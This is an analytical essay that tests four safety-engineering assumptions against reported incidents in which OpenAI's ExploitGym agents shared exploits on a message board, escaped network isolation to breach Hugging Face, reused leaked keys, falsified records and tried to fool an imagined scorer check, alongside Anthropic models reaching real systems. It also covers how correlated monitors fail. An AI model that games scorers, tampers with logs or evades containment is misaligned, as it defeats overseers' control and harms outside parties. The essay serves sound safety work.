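Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI describes this mainly as a search for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

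OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They spent only six days on the company's premises and had to rely on one of OpenAI's models to read most of the transcripts.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the incidents occurred across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The models had been given hacking exercises and told they were in a simulation without internet access. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies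 during cyber tests* (2026), a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

At Anthropic, people had left a connection open, a systematic fault like the wrong pressure limit in the reactor's trip. Once someone corrects the setting, the connection stays closed unless someone changes the setting again. At OpenAI, by contrast, agents searched for ways around the restrictions. The company fixed the flaws it had found by 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

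The distinction is clearer for how the models got access than for what they did with it. In *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, Paganini (2026) reports that Anthropic's three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that their targets were real. A configuration error does not explain that difference. OpenAI's agents would have had less reason to search if people had removed the impossible tasks.

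### Four assumptions

Much of safety engineering depends on four assumptions: failures follow a stable distribution, safeguards fail independently, engineers can define where a system will operate, and the source of a failure does not respond to the defence. Security engineers reject the last assumption for human attackers, but like safety engineers, they rely on boundaries and layers of protection. The table applies all four assumptions to the main ways an AI system can cause harm.

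| Assumption | Honest model error | Attack by a user | Theft of weights | System acting against its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures follow a stable distribution | Roughly, until the model or its use changes | No, because users adapt | No, because thieves adapt | No, at least when agents share discoveries |
| Safeguards fail independently | Only if they have no important cause of failure in common | Not if one trick defeats several | Not if one account gives access to several | Not if they share a service the agents can reach |
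| The operating domain can be bounded | Yes for narrow uses, rarely for a public chatbot | Partly, by restricting access | Yes, until someone takes a copy | Only while containment works |
| The source of failure does not respond to the defence | Yes | No | No | No, judging by OpenAI's agents |

### Does the failure rate stay the same?

A failure rate can be useful for unintentional errors. If a model reads the same kind of maintenance note every day, its error rate last month is reasonable evidence of its error rate next month. The company would need new evidence after changing the model, its instructions or the kind of notes it reads.

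OpenAI's findings show how much such changes can matter. Over part of one training run, its model increasingly probed equipment outside its task. Agents also tended to use the message board more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This result is preliminary, but it suggests that a model's failure rate depends on the setting in which it runs. The same is true of a valve, which wears faster in a corrosive liquid.

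Unlike valves, however, AI agents can tell each other about new ways to fail. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from a Hugging Face server, and within hours the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The participation rate measured the day before would have been a very poor estimate of the rate after the discovery.

The usual statistics would also have given false confidence after the attack. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined. Treating the agents as independent trials gives a 58% chance that an agent joins, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the agents read the same messages, and about 95% of those involved ran on the same model. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200, and the next group of agents could behave very differently.

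Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, has another weakness. It combines the chance that a test had an open connection with the chance that a model then used it to get into a real system. If only a few runs had an open connection, the chance that a model would use one this way could be much higher than one in 23,500.

Developers could settle the question for a particular use by publishing predictions. Before releasing a model, a developer would predict how often the model will break a given rule in the first three months, then compare the prediction with what happens. If the predictions stayed accurate through several new models, safety engineers could reasonably use them. A sudden rise in violations after one user or agent shared a new trick would show that the rate was too unstable for a safety calculation.

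Too few thefts of model weights are known for such a test, because successful thefts are rare or secret. A single theft may also be enough to release a model permanently.

### Do the safeguards fail separately?

OpenAI's test computers had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Many research tasks used the same server and, until the fixes in early July, the same login. The agents used the server to communicate with one another and to get around the network restrictions. The shared server was a common cause of failure, like the single engineering workstation that can change the pressure limit on both channels of the reactor's trip.

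Separate test runs also affected each other. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. A safety engineer who treated each run as an independent trial would have missed this connection.

OpenAI now says that every security goal needs several independent controls, and is adding separate network restrictions around each test environment and around the larger group of computers. This is sensible, but independence is harder to establish when one AI system checks another. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively, and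 a second reviewer running on GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but a shared blind spot would be enough to make both checks fail.

Safeguards can also depend on the same records. If a live monitor and a later investigator read the same altered record, both may be misled. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands that agents had run or of the results. These were small, obvious experiments, but more careful tampering would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to alter such records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs.

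Testing whether safeguards are independent means counting how often they fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If the monitors are independent, about 1% of dangerous actions will get past both. If 6% get past both, adding the second monitor reduces missed actions by only 40%, instead of the 90% expected from independent monitors. The test should include actions designed to get past both monitors, since a user or an agent may look for them. For weight theft, the equivalent test is to give testers one stolen employee account and count how many layers of protection they get through with it.

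### Can developers draw a boundary?

A public chatbot has no clear operating domain, but ExploitGym seemed to have one, because each agent had one kind of task on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards partly because it expected the isolation to contain the models. IEC TR 63069 lets safety engineers make a similar assumption when they work inside a protected "security environment", and both assumptions need evidence that the boundary will hold.

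In Anthropic's case, the models' instructions also included the false boundary. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so they could mistake a real company's computer for part of the exercise. A hazard analysis based on the written description of the test would have contained the same mistake.

OpenAI's experience suggests that keeping model weights within a boundary takes care, even though a company can list every copy. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind most of the attack. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Nobody had stolen it, but a company can't properly protect a copy it doesn't know about. If weights are stolen, the company loses control of the domain altogether.

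A developer could test a boundary against capable agents by listing every outside system the agents are allowed to reach, then having testers who know the design use equally capable agents to look for a way to reach anything else. One success would show that the boundary was not secure. If the testers found no way through, that would be evidence only for that configuration and that amount of effort, and the developer would have to repeat the test after changing the network or the model. For ordinary use, the developer could compare a random sample of requests with the uses its risk assessment covers. If a large share fell outside those uses, the stated domain would be a poor description of actual use.

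### Does the source of failure respond?

Users and thieves often change their methods when a developer adds a filter, but unintentional errors do not change in response. It is hard to say whether an AI agent is more like a thief, who may adapt to a safeguard, or an error, which does not.

The strongest evidence comes from a safeguard that did not exist. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out a way to produce correct answers to their tasks. In OpenAI's version of the test, they could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive this imaginary check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. (The evidence for what agents believed comes from the reasoning they wrote down as they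 worked.)

These agents planned around an inspection that nobody intended to carry out, which a sticking valve does not do. The assumption that the source of failure does not respond to the defence was therefore false for them. The investigation has many uncertainties, but this behaviour is hard to explain as a series of random mistakes.

The agents seem to have responded to safeguards because the safeguards were obstacles to a passing score. That is enough to make security methods relevant, even though the behavior does not show that the agents' goals were opposed to their developers' goals. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was to fool the automatic scorer, never to fool people. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

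Intent is a poor basis for classifying this incident. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the models had not acted with malicious intent, and suggested that they might not even have considered their actions cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, this would probably be a safety failure for OpenAI, because nobody told the agents to attack, and a security failure for Hugging Face, which still had to remove an intruder.

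The training process also complicates the argument. Quintin Pope argues that training does not adapt to defeat the developer, and nothing in OpenAI's report contradicts him. But training did reward some agents for cheating. OpenAI says it has closed off most of the ways of cheating it has observed, though some still occur. Training can reinforce those that remain, so the developer may see one failure replaced by another even though training has no aim of its own.

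A controlled experiment could distinguish error from a search for ways around safeguards. Researchers would give three groups of identical agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment. The first group would have no check on cheating, the second would have a check on one method, and the third would be told falsely that it had the same check. If agents do not respond to safeguards, the real check should stop the cheating it covers and leave other methods about as common as in the first group. If agents do respond, other methods should be more common in both the second and third groups than in the first.

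### What each discipline would have noticed

Some warning signs of the Hugging Face breach were visible in time to act, although such signs are easier to see afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several and failed to act on them.

A safety engineer would probably have started with the tasks. ExploitGym had estimated that about 30–40% of its target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. In a hazard analysis, the engineer might have asked what a very persistent agent would do if it could not succeed and nobody had told it when to stop. The engineer should also have treated earlier events as near misses: agents began leaving notes for one another in May and first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

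A security engineer would have looked at the shared server and login. In IEC 62443's terms, the server was a conduit between zones and needed its own protections. The agents were also running attack software as part of the test, which was good reason to treat everything they ran as hostile. OpenAI had network controls and alarms, but now says its rules reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

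Each discipline could also have missed something important. A safety analysis of one agent might not have covered hundreds of them working together, some of which risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A security review might have closed the network routes without examining why the agents were looking for them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

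Security engineers' usual picture of an attacker does not fit AI systems well either. OpenAI's agents had advanced skills and a lot of computing power but no apparent wish to harm Hugging Face, so they are hard to place on IEC 62443's scale. They were also inside the system under test, whereas a threat model usually starts with an outsider trying to get in. OpenAI now advises other organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by how much people can attend to at once.

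Anthropic's problem was simpler, because testing the connection before each exercise could have shown that the computers were online. Safety engineers would call this a proof test and security engineers would call it checking a control, but both would do much the same thing.

OpenAI had its clearest chance to intervene on 27 June, when a security alarm went off. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The senior staff who handled incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant. Something similar happened at Petro Rabigh in 2017, when engineers blamed the first shutdown on faulty equipment and the intruders remained in the network.

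OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety incident and security incident. It is now specifying which teams must respond and who can stop a test. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this judgement knowing what to look for. When that system raises one of its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the alarm on 27 June should have stopped the test, because the responders had already found that it was real.
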